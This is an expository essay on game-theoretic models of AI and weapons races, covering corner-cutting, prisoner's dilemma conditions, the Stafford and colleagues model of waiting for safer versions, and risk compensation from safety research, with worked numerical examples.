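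Luck makes corner-cutting less rewarding, and as m approaches zero nobody takes any risk. This effect is strongest when capabilities are public. Two states that know they are level have a strong reason to cut corners if the smallest lead decides the race, but luck makes that reason much weaker. States that know only their own capability expect a larger gap, so a little luck changes their chances less. With an enmity of 0.9 and a spread of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that making capabilities public lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. The increase can be small. At the same enmity and spread, the formulas for a race without luck give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private.

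Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. The case fits the model only up to that point, because in the model a state that discovers such a lead should relax, but the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. The size of an arsenal is also a poor measure of how carefully a state develops its weapons.

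In another version, the loser also runs dangerous tests, so overall safety is a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. Each state's caution then protects it less, and both take more risks.

### Firms that divide their resources

In Armstrong's model, more safety directly reduces a team's speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of intellectual work. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

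They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. As an invented example, suppose success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, each of two firms loses 20 if there is a disaster, and whichever firm wins has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so each firm would prefer that nobody reached the goal. But a firm expects −8 if it stays out while its rival goes ahead, and −5 if it races with an even chance of winning. As Dziuda puts it in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why some company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they continue to build the technology.

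The critical size matters for policies that restrict computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that size. In a market with few firms, extra resources may make development safer.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons for labs to hurry. One is the prize for arriving first, and the other is that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that racing labs get through the critical period in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the labs instead followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would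 last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4%.

At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by 0.083. A lab that counted only its third of the hazard and discounted the future by 0.25% a month, but did not care about the prize, would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest of the haste to the prize. The prize accounts for 65% of the gap in risk (44% if the risk at full speed is 25%), averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the two causes. These figures depend on the assumed racing speed, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs choose that speed.

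Restraint by one firm helps in both models, but to different degrees. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only part of the way, and Gan notes that with other prizes their response may not reinforce the restraint.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The two drug firms were in a prisoner's dilemma when the accident risk was 20%, but at 30% each was willing to test if the other would. People in AI policy disagree about which of these games states are playing. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post of August 2026, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that an arms-control equilibrium would be "extremely unstable", since a state that broke out of it could gain a decisive advantage. It also quotes Hunter Ash, who argues that, unlike with nuclear weapons, building AI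 and using it are the same act, so the loser cannot retaliate.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a condition that separates the two games. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. Each can develop carefully or accelerate, and a careful country beats an accelerating one with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

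(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both developed carefully. If c is 3, it is also an equilibrium for both to develop carefully. However large c is, it remains an equilibrium for both to accelerate, because a country whose rival accelerates loses c whether or not it accelerates too.

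The August 2026 post reaches a similar result for a choice between building and not building. Let q be the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, W the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a disaster. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building alone is better than that only if (1 − q)·W > q·D, so the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when q exceeds

q\* = W / (W + D)

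If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk of disaster cancels the expected benefit of winning. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% risk does. Commenters question the ratio. One points out that a leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing may value winning very highly, which would lower the ratio.

q\* does not depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. But how bad it is to lose does affect how much each side must trust the other. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and q is 20%. If losing is worth −1, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is worth −5, the threshold rises to 71%. Aschenbrenner's fear is therefore a good reason to expect an agreement to be fragile, but it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

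Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, go further and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest whatever its rival does. In their model, a state can pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. A safe victory is worth 1, a disaster −C, and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W here is the winner's advantage. Luck affects who wins, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

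For two equal states with W = 1 and little luck (a decisiveness of 10), the formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does. Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. More luck or a smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds. If one state has a lead of 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds to its score, it pauses once C exceeds about 1.4, but the laggard races until C reaches about 3.6.

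In Roussel and colleagues' model, pausing can be worthwhile against a racing rival because the pausing state may still win. At parity it wins 18% of the time, which lowers the chance of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough, this reduction is worth more than a better chance of victory. A pausing state in this model still develops the technology, slowly and without risk, whereas under an actual moratorium nobody would develop it. In the models of Abraham and colleagues and of the August 2026 post, the danger does not fall if only one side holds back, so doing so is not worthwhile however costly a disaster would be. The post's author adds in a comment that this would change if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster, because each side could then remove one source of danger by stopping.

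Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the creation of national AI safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control. These show concern, but not that any government rates the harm from a disaster above the thresholds. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the prisoner's dilemma also overstates the gains from winning, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race.

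### Choosing again and learning

In these one-move games, a pause is a level of caution rather than a period of time, so players learn nothing from it. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, a state would pause until the gain from further safety fell below the gain from acting before its rival.

Some of the models do include time. In a repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, the countries choose again after each round in which AGI does not arrive. They can sustain careful development by threatening to accelerate, provided AGI is unlikely in any one round and they do better in the meantime if both are cautious than if both accelerate. But the risk of acceleration is the same in every round, however long they have been careful. In Gan's model, labs accumulate safety knowledge but cannot change their research share as that knowledge grows. In the model of Stafford and colleagues,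 a player can hold back a risky version, become better at making it safe and then decide again, while its rival does the same.

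## The 2022 model of waiting to learn: its rules and how it differs from earlier races

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, two states each want to be the first to use a new technology successfully, because the winner gains a decisive military or political advantage. An accident by either state harms both.

### The rules of the game

Each player has a knowledge level K of 1, 2 or 3, and both players can see both levels. In every period, each chooses a capability level C from 0 to its own K, without knowing the other's choice. Choosing 0 means waiting. A player at level 2 can also deploy a modest version of the technology (C = 1) or the most capable version it knows how to build (C = 2).

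Versions can differ in how people use a weapon as well as in its design. Stafford and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with President Eisenhower's decision to authorise American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. The commanders could then respond even if they lost contact with the president, but Eisenhower knew that someone further down the chain of command might start a nuclear war by mistake.

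A deployment can succeed, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly, for instance because the enemy has a good defence. The risk of disaster is δ₀ if the player deploys at the limit of its knowledge (C = K), and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys one level below it. The probability of a harmless failure depends only on capability. It is σ₁ for C = 1 and a smaller σ₂ for C = 2. The deployment succeeds with the remaining probability.

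In one of their illustrations, Stafford and colleagues set σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05 and δ₁ = 0.05, and let δ₀ vary. With δ₀ = 0.2, a player below level 3 has these options:

| Deployment | Disaster | Harmless failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge 1, capability 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Knowledge 2, capability 1 | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Knowledge 2, capability 2 | 20% | 5% | 75% |

At capability 1, a player with more knowledge uses a more sophisticated design that does the same job more safely. At knowledge level 2, the player chooses between a 5% risk with a 45% chance of success and a 20% risk with a 75% chance of success. In the model, σ₁ − σ₂ must be larger than δ₀ − δ₁, so the more capable version always has the better chance of success.

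If both players deploy in the same period, the one with the more capable version goes first. The other deploys only if the first deployment fails harmlessly. If both chose the same capability, a coin toss decides who goes first.

If nobody has won and no disaster has happened by the end of the period, each player below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, independently of the other. A player at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can no longer cause a disaster and always wins if it gets a shot. Since it can deploy the most capable version, it always gets the first shot against a player at a lower level. If both players reach level 3 at the same time, each wins with probability 1/2.

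The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. After a disaster, both get −1. Each payoff is 1 less than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so both players would rather lose than suffer the disaster. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would hardly give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might.

If the race never ended, each player would get −q, which is worse than winning but better than losing. This could happen only if players at level 3 never deployed, but a player at that level would deploy because doing so wins the race safely.

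### One period of play

Suppose one player is at level 2 and the other at level 1, which the model calls the *gap state*. The leader deploys its most capable version and the laggard deploys the only version it has. With the numbers above, the leader goes first, winning 75% of the time and causing a disaster 20% of the time. The laggard gets its turn in the remaining 5%. It wins in 1.5% of all cases and causes a disaster in 1%, and the race continues in the other 2.5%.

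The players then find out whether they have learned anything. With α = 0.25, the leader reaches level 3 a quarter of the time and then wins in the next period. In 19% of cases, only the laggard moves up, which produces the *tie state*, with both players at level 2. Otherwise neither learns anything and they face the same choice again.

If the leader had deployed the modest version, both versions would have had capability 1, and the laggard would have gone first half the time. The leader would then win only 34% of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall only from 21% to 19%. The fall is small because, although the leader's own deployment is much safer, the laggard is more likely to get a chance to deploy, and its technology is no safer than before.

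### When two equal players both wait

The tie state is the easiest to solve. If both players wait until one of them reaches level 3, there is no disaster, and each is equally likely to win. Waiting is therefore worth

−e/2

Now suppose one player deploys the modest version once while its rival waits. With probability δ₁ it causes a disaster, which costs 1. With probability σ₁ it fails harmlessly, and the players are back to an even race worth −e/2. Otherwise it wins and gets 0. Deploying once is worth

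−δ₁ − σ₁·e/2

A player is willing to wait only if this is no better than −e/2, which means

e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁

The player could also deploy its most capable version, so both wait only if e(1 − σ₂) ≤ 2δ₀ also holds. In the example, the temptation to deploy the modest version rules out mutual waiting if enmity is above 0.2, whereas the temptation to deploy the most capable version would do so only above 0.42.

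Dividing by 1 − σ₁ makes the condition easier to interpret:

δ₁ / (1 − σ₁) ≥ e/2

The left side is the chance of disaster, given that a deployment ends the race. For the modest version this is 0.05/0.5, or 10%. The right side is what a player expects to lose by leaving the race to chance. At an enmity of 0.8, two equal players would both wait only if the left side were at least 40% for every version available to them.

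In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams that know they are equally capable always drop all precautions, because either could win by being slightly less careful than the other. In the 2022 model, a player that wants to get ahead must accept a risk of at least δ₁, and if that risk is high enough, both wait. Mutual waiting therefore depends partly on the limited choice of versions, because at least one player would deploy a version that often wins and rarely goes wrong if the players could build one.

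The rate of learning, α, does not appear in the condition. Two equal players are as willing to wait a century as a year for a safe version, because delay itself does them no harm. By contrast, the rule for a player without a rival depended on how fast research lowers the risk and how fast the hazards of waiting accumulate.

### Which equilibria the model considers

Stafford and colleagues look for Markov-perfect equilibria in which both players follow the same strategy and never choose at random. Such a strategy consists of the three capability levels a player chooses when ahead, behind and tied at level 2. For example, (1, 0, 1) means deploying the modest version when ahead or tied and waiting when behind. A player has three options when ahead, two when behind and three when tied, so only 18 such strategies exist.

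Several of them may be equilibria at once. In the tie state of the example, with an enmity of 0.15, there are three:

| What both players do when tied | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | −0.08 |
| Deploy the modest version | 9% | −0.16 |
| Deploy the most capable version | 21% | −0.27 |

A player that waits while its rival deploys the modest version gets −0.18, so it would rather deploy too. The two drug firms were in a similar position when the accident risk was 30%.

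When this happens, Stafford and colleagues report the equilibrium with the lowest chance of disaster. Their risk figures are therefore best cases that assume rivals coordinate on caution. They acknowledge that real rivals may fail to do so, and find that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. A race with a reported risk of zero, like this one, could still end in disaster if each side expected the other to cut corners.

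The restriction to Markov strategies also matters here because it excludes cooperation through threats. Suppose that both players in the example promise to wait, and to deploy their most capable versions from then on if either breaks the promise. A breach that wins the race or causes a disaster ends the game, so the threat can be carried out only if the breach fails harmlessly, which happens half the time with the modest version. Even so, the threat nearly doubles the highest enmity at which both players wait, from 0.20 to 0.39. The threat is credible because deploying the most capable version is itself an equilibrium.

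*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies agreements of this kind in a companion model. The leader gives the laggard some of its older technology, and in return the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the agreement, they race from then on. The paper compares this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power in return for not seeking the bomb. Players who ignored the past could not make such a bargain, because a leader that stopped sharing would not be punished.

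Stafford and colleagues focus on material conditions and leave such agreements, asymmetric equilibria and random choices to later research. Random choices could also matter, because states often have to make them in the arms-race models of Fearon and of Jackson and Morelli.

### What is new compared with arms races and patent races

Neither an infinite horizon nor a stock that grows over time was new in 2022. Fearon's states already accumulated weapons. In patent races, Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, had already given each firm a stock of knowledge z that grows with its research effort u and may decay at a rate d:

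dz/dt = u − d·z

The firm makes the discovery at a hazard rate that depends on both effort and knowledge:

h = λu + γz^ψ

If γ is zero, a firm's chance of making the discovery depends only on its current effort, and the race is memoryless. If γ is positive, past work also raises that chance. A firm that already knows a lot can then do less research, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Doraszelski gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example of rivals pushing each other to work harder. After the company Celera entered the race in 1998, the publicly funded Human Genome Project greatly increased its pace and moved its target date from 2005 to 2003.

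| | Fearon's arms race | Doraszelski's patent race | Stafford and colleagues' race |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over | Weapons | Knowledge, which may decay | Knowledge, which never decays |
| How it grows | By one unit whenever a state pays | Steadily, with research effort | By chance, at no cost |
| Benefit of holding back | Saves money | Saves money | Avoids risk now and may allow a safer deployment later |
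| How the race ends | Enough weapons for peace, or war | One firm makes the discovery | One player wins, or a disaster hits both |
| Main loss | Spending on arms, and war | Research that wins no prize | The shared disaster |
| Are later payoffs worth less? | Yes | Yes | No |

Fearon's race can stop once both states have enough weapons, but the race for knowledge in the 2022 model has no such stopping point. A player at level 2 cannot predict when its rival will reach level 3, at which point the rival deploys and wins.

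In Doraszelski's model, a laggard can try to catch up by working harder. In the 2022 model, both players have the same chance α of moving up whatever they do, so a laggard's only alternative to relying on luck is to deploy a dangerous version. This separates the decision to take a risk from the decision to do research, but it may also make laggards look more reckless than they would be if they could spend more on research.

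In many patent-race models, the loss comes from research by firms that do not win. Research costs nothing in the 2022 model, so there is no such loss. But the players share any disaster, so competition harms them both when it leads one of them to deploy a version that neither would want deployed if there were no race.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager say they know of no earlier model in any discipline that combines progress that depends on chance, stocks of knowledge that grow, players who make choices throughout, and accidents that affect everyone. Each feature had appeared before. Harris and Vickers included chance and repeated choices in 1987, and Armstrong and colleagues included accidents that affect everyone. Combining the features lets researchers study whether a player would wait for safety while a rival was also learning.

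A player who waits in the 2022 model gives up only one turn, and may know more by the next. In the patent race of Fudenberg and colleagues, by contrast, a firm that stops research has to leave the race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms whose technology may cause a market collapse, and there too a firm that stops advancing can never start again, so stopping for safety means giving up any further progress.

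### Deploying first to forestall a reckless rival

Because the players share the risk, each has a motive that patent races lack, to prevent a rival's riskier deployment. The next example isolates this motive by assuming that the leader does not care who wins and wants only to avoid a disaster. The race is in the gap state, with the same numbers as before. Each player repeats its choice until the state changes, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the modest version. The table shows the chance that the race ends in disaster.

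| What the leader does | The laggard waits | The laggard deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 4% | 29% |
| Deploys the modest version | 8% | 22% |
| Deploys its most capable version | 21% | 21% |

The leader should wait if the laggard waits, but if the laggard deploys, waiting is the leader's most dangerous option. Its safest choice is then its most capable version, despite the 20% risk, because this version goes first and leaves the laggard a chance to deploy only one time in twenty. Even a leader with no interest in winning would deploy a technology it knew to be dangerous, because it expected its rival to do worse. Stafford and colleagues compare this to preventive attacks, in which a state strikes because it fears what will happen if it does not.

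Part of the effect comes from the rule about the first shot. Stafford and colleagues argue that changing this rule should not alter their results much, because even a victory too late to prevent a rival's accident in the same period would still prevent later ones. In this example, however, the rule makes a considerable difference. If both deployments always took effect, so that either could cause a disaster whatever happened to the other, the most capable version would raise the total risk to 37%. The modest version would still be safer than waiting, but by less than one percentage point. The motive is therefore strong only if winning disarms the rival almost immediately.

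If an accident harms only the player that causes it, no player has a reason to forestall its rival's accidents. Stafford and colleagues give the example of American military aviation during the Second World War, when accidents in the United States killed more than 15,000 people as the armed forces rushed new aircraft into service. The main results still hold in a version of the model with private risks of this kind, because ordinary rivalry is enough to produce them.

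### If waiting has a cost

The condition for mutual waiting assumes that a period without a decision costs nothing. In reality, the players may have to pay for research, and they do without whatever good the technology could do. Suppose that each undecided period costs each player k, on the scale where a disaster costs 1. Two equal players who wait for level 3 expect to go through

T = 1 / (1 − (1 − α)²)

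undecided periods, because 1 − (1 − α)² is the chance that at least one of them moves up in any given period. Both wait only if

δ₁ / (1 − σ₁) ≥ e/2 + k·T

and the same holds for δ₀ and σ₂. The rate of learning now matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.15 and the other numbers unchanged, the left side is 0.10 and e/2 is 0.075, which leaves 0.025 for the cost of the wait. If α is 0.25, the expected wait is 2.3 periods, and the players can bear a cost of about 0.011 per period. If α is 0.01, the wait is about 50 periods, and they can bear only 0.0005. A cost that hardly matters when safety is near can make waiting impossible when it is far off.

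Stafford and colleagues consider what would happen if the players had to pay for research. A state might then deploy despite the danger, to escape the cost of a long race, much as Fearon's states may fight at the outset to avoid an expensive build-up. The authors expect this to be rare because states usually have other technologies to invest in, and they find it difficult to name a case in which research for an arms race became unsustainably expensive. But even a small cost is enough to upset an agreement to wait if learning is slow and the players are close to indifferent between waiting and deploying.

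Stafford and Trager's companion model includes both kinds of cost. Players pay for each period of research and benefit in every period from the knowledge they already have. A player that falls too far behind may then drop out for good, while no player in the 2022 model ever has reason to drop out.

A less obvious effect of impatience is that it gives weight to what players get before the race ends, especially when α is small. Suppose players get −q in each period before the race ends and 0, −e or −1 in each period after it, and value each period 10% less than the one before. Mutual waiting is then worth a weighted average of −e/2 and −q. The weight on −q is about 20% when α = 0.25 and about 85% when α = 0.01.

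If q is larger than e/2, both players would prefer an immediate coin toss to an endless stand-off, and impatience makes them less willing to wait. With an enmity of 0.15 and q = 0.14, they still wait if learning is fast, but not if it is slow. If q is smaller than e/2, they prefer the stand-off and fear its end, so impatience makes them more willing to wait. A model without discounting therefore does not always overstate how willing rivals would be to wait.

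*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that profit from their technology while they develop it. Each firm earns more when its own capability is higher and its rival's is lower, until a disaster ends both firms' profits. Holding back lowers a firm's profits immediately, while much of the benefit comes from protecting later profits, so impatience makes firms in this model less willing to hold back.

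### If learning takes more than time

Players in the 2022 model learn while they wait. Stafford and colleagues quote two RAND Corporation researchers, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who expect the greatest danger immediately after AI makes a new military capability possible, and less danger as people gain experience with it. The quotation supports the idea that risk falls over time, but it calls the dangerous time a "break-in period", which suggests that people learn partly by using the technology. In the model, a player learns just as fast if it never deploys anything.

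Players also don't learn from a failed deployment, whether their own or a rival's. By contrast, the Castle Bravo test taught weapon designers something about lithium-7 that their calculations had missed. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) analyses a developer that has no rival and learns both from advancing the technology and from waiting. Advancing is risky because it cannot be undone, and waiting is a disadvantage because the developer is impatient. If players can learn some of what they need to know only by using the technology, α should be lower for players who wait, and they will be less inclined to wait where waiting has a disadvantage.

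Competitors can also learn from a rival's progress. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir study a two-stage innovation contest in which nobody knows at the start whether the first stage can be completed. When one competitor completes it, the others learn that the goal is achievable, which encourages them, and that they are behind, which discourages them. In the 2022 model, a player learns only that it is behind when a rival advances, because both players know from the beginning that level 3 exists and that they can reach it.

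Waiting is also perfectly safe in the 2022 model, since only a new deployment can cause a disaster. This assumption fits a weapon that does no harm until somebody builds and uses it, but not an AI system that is already running and remains dangerous while its developer pauses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger continues during a pause for as long as the most advanced capability exceeds what safety knowledge can support. Pausing reduces the danger gradually, as safety knowledge catches up.

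### If the final version is not perfectly safe

Players at level 2 wait because they expect a version that cannot go wrong. Suppose instead that the first player to reach level 3 causes a disaster with probability r, and otherwise wins. If both wait, each expects to lose r + (1 − r)·e/2, so both wait only if

δ₁ / (1 − σ₁) ≥ r + (1 − r)·e/2

and again the same must hold for the most capable version. In the running example, a perfectly safe final version makes mutual waiting possible up to an enmity of 0.20. A remaining risk of 5% lowers this limit to about 0.11, and a remaining risk of more than 10% makes mutual waiting impossible however friendly the players are. They have no reason to wait for a version that is as dangerous as the modest one they already have.

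Stafford and colleagues checked this assumption in an extension in which level 3 is like the other levels. A player at level 3 that deploys its most capable version then runs the same risk δ₀ as a less knowledgeable player deploying at its own limit, though it is more likely to succeed. They found that the danger depends on enmity and on the gap between the players in largely the same way as in the original model. That makes these patterns more credible, but it doesn't do the same for the amount of danger. In the original model, the race becomes safe as soon as anyone reaches level 3, so every period in which the players hold back brings them closer to guaranteed safety.

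## What the 2022 model finds about safety research, laggards and shared knowledge

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a player that deploys at the limit of its knowledge causes a disaster with probability δ₀. Research that lowers δ₀ makes each such deployment safer, and would make the whole race safer if the players went on behaving as before. But a player that was holding back its best version because it was too dangerous may now deploy it. Economists call this response *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

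### How safer technology can make a race riskier

Stafford and colleagues illustrate the effect with a race in the gap state between players whose enmity is 0.3. The modest version causes a disaster 5% of the time (δ₁ = 0.05). As in the earlier examples, σ₁ = 0.5, σ₂ = 0.05 and α = 0.25. Only δ₀ varies, which is the risk of disaster from both the leader's most capable version and the only version the laggard can build. The table, calculated from the model's rules, shows the equilibrium with the lowest chance of disaster.

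| δ₀ | Leader | Laggard | Both, if the laggard catches up | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 21% | Waits | Waits | Modest version | 3.7% |
| 17% to 21% | Modest version | Waits | Most capable version | 9% to 10% |
| Below 17% | Most capable version | Deploys | Most capable version | About 1.07 × δ₀ |

The paper itself gives the two turning points as about 17% and 20%.

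Suppose δ₀ starts at 25% and research slowly brings it down. Nothing changes until it reaches 21%, when tied players begin to prefer their most capable version. A tie is now worth about −0.34 to each player instead of −0.22, so the leader no longer wants to give the laggard time to catch up. It deploys its modest version, although that version is no safer than before. At 17%, the laggard decides that its own crude version is worth the risk of deploying. The leader responds by deploying its most capable version, partly to go first, and the chance of disaster rises from 9% to 18%.

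From there on, the chance of disaster falls along with δ₀, but in this example it never gets back down to the 3.7% it was when δ₀ was 25%. The model requires δ₀ to be larger than δ₁, which is 5% here, and even when δ₀ is almost that low, the race ends in disaster just over 5% of the time. Research that makes every version safer can make the race safer than it was at the start, but only if it cuts both risks to about a seventh of their original size. Halving them, from 25% and 5%, raises the chance of disaster from 3.7% to 13%.

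Stafford and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the tie state, which they call Proposition 1. They assume that σ₁ lies in a middle range and that δ₁ is low enough. Let P be the lowest chance of disaster in any of the equilibria they consider. There is then a threshold δ₀\* such that

P rises steadily with δ₀ while δ₀ < δ₀\*

P = π once δ₀ ≥ δ₀\*

where π is a constant, smaller than the value P reaches just below the threshold. In the example, P climbs to 22% as δ₀ approaches 21%, then drops to 8.7% and stays there. For the gap state they rely on numerical calculations, which show the same rise and fall over a wide range of values.

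### When safety research does lower the risk

Rivals who already deploy the most dangerous version they can build have no caution left to lose. Making that version safer then lowers the risk of the race, and bitter rivals are more likely to be in this position. The paper repeats its example with an enmity of 0.6, and the model's rules give these chances of disaster:

| δ₀ | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 |
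|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 28% | 3.7% | 30% |
| 19% | 9.6% | 20% |
| 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

A research programme that cuts δ₀ from 28% to 16% nearly halves the danger between the bitter rivals but raises it from 3.7% to 17% between the friendlier ones. The friendlier pair had been holding back, and the research removes their reason to hold back. They are still never in more danger than the bitter pair. In the model, higher enmity either raises the lowest attainable risk or leaves it unchanged, so reducing enmity cannot backfire as safety research can.

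The jumps are sudden partly because a player can choose only between a modest and a most capable version, so a tiny improvement can make it switch from one to the other. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model by Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and two others, in which competitors can pick any point on a curve that trades safety against performance. In that model too, competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. But for the breakthrough to leave everyone worse off, it must improve safety at all levels of performance, and one particular formula must determine the winner. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. Competitors who have already reached the highest performance available to them cannot respond to better safety by taking more risk, so it always helps them. The 2022 model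 gives the same result for bitter rivals.

Risk compensation doesn't need a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* works through a single AI company that chooses how capable a system to deploy. Let C be the capability it chooses, S the amount of safety work that others have done, and k the value of life without the system, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as zero. The chance of survival is exp(−C/S), and the company maximises

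exp(−C/S) · (C + k)

Setting the derivative to zero gives C = S − k, or no deployment at all if S is below k. The chance of survival at that choice is

exp(−(1 − k/S))

With k = 1, the company deploys nothing as long as S is at most 1, and survival is certain. The chance of survival is 61% at S = 2 and 47% at S = 4. It keeps falling as S rises because the company always finds more capability worth deploying. If the company can use only so much capability, say C = 3, the decline stops at S = 4. Raising S to 8 then increases the chance of survival to 69%, and raising it to 30 increases the chance to 90%. The post compares this to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly and few people would die in crashes. Early safety improvements led more people to fly, and later ones made each flight much safer.

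It is unclear how much risk compensation happens in reality. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, the evidence is especially strong in stock-car racing, where driving slightly faster can win a race, but many studies in other fields have found little or no compensation. The post's author expects it to be partial in most cases and adds that it may take years to appear, because people need time to notice that something has become safer. A commenter objected that AI developers were not holding back much in the first place, which would leave safety work little restraint to undo. The author agreed that this was probably true at the time, but expected developers to hold back more as systems became more dangerous.

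*AI Safety* (2024) reaches a similarly gloomy conclusion for a different reason. If an AI system is bound to fail eventually, safety measures may postpone the failure until the system is more powerful and can do more damage. In the same way, if a climber is bound to fall, chalk that helps her climb higher makes the fall worse. The 2022 model cannot represent this effect because every disaster in it is equally harmful.

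Stafford and colleagues apply their finding to robotic weapons. Major military powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous ones, for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. Partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them while they are still quite dangerous. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back safety results until the results are good enough to make a large difference, or work on making a less powerful version safer, so that states choose it over a more powerful one.

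The advice about the less powerful version works well in one part of the earlier example. With an enmity of 0.3 and the risk of the most capable version, δ₀, at 19%, the race ends in disaster 9.6% of the time. Reducing the risk of the less powerful version from 5% to 3% lowers that to 4.9%, because tied players now stick to it. Reducing δ₀ from 19% to 16% instead raises the chance of disaster from 9.6% to 17%. But if δ₀ is 25%, the same reduction in the risk of the less powerful version raises the chance of disaster slightly, from 3.7% to 4.9%, because a leader who would have waited now deploys. Anyone using the model to decide what to publish has to know fairly precisely how close the rivals are to changing their minds.

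Stafford and colleagues say explicitly that they do not think sharing safety research on weapons is always harmful. There are also reasons for care unrelated to risk compensation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that joint safety research may advance a rival's capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

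### Close races and capable laggards

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is greatest when the teams are level, and a team that catches up gains speed but learns nothing about safety. In the 2022 model, a player that catches up gains knowledge that lowers the risk of a version of capability 1 from δ₀ to δ₁. Stafford and colleagues compare the players to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner who is only somewhat behind may be able to win by cutting a corner.

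Let L be what a laggard expects to lose if it keeps waiting. Deploying its crude version saves it L if the deployment succeeds, which has probability 1 − σ₁ − δ₀. If the deployment causes a disaster, the laggard loses a further 1 − L. Ignoring the small differences that depend on who goes first, the gamble is worthwhile if

(1 − σ₁) · L > δ₀

High enmity makes L large. The paper calls the other factor, 1 − σ₁, *low-tech performance*. It measures how well a version of capability 1 works when the accident risks are held fixed. A laggard won't gamble if its weapon barely works or if it doesn't much mind losing, however high the other factor is.

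Proposition 2 turns this into a comparison between the gap state and the tie state. It holds if δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is in a middle range, and learning is either slow enough or fast enough. For some threshold τ, there are three cases:

- If e(1 − σ₁) > τ, the gap state is more dangerous.
- If 2δ₁ < e(1 − σ₁) ≤ τ, the tie state is more dangerous.
- If e(1 − σ₁) ≤ 2δ₁, there is no danger in either state.

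The condition in the last case is the one under which two equal players both wait.

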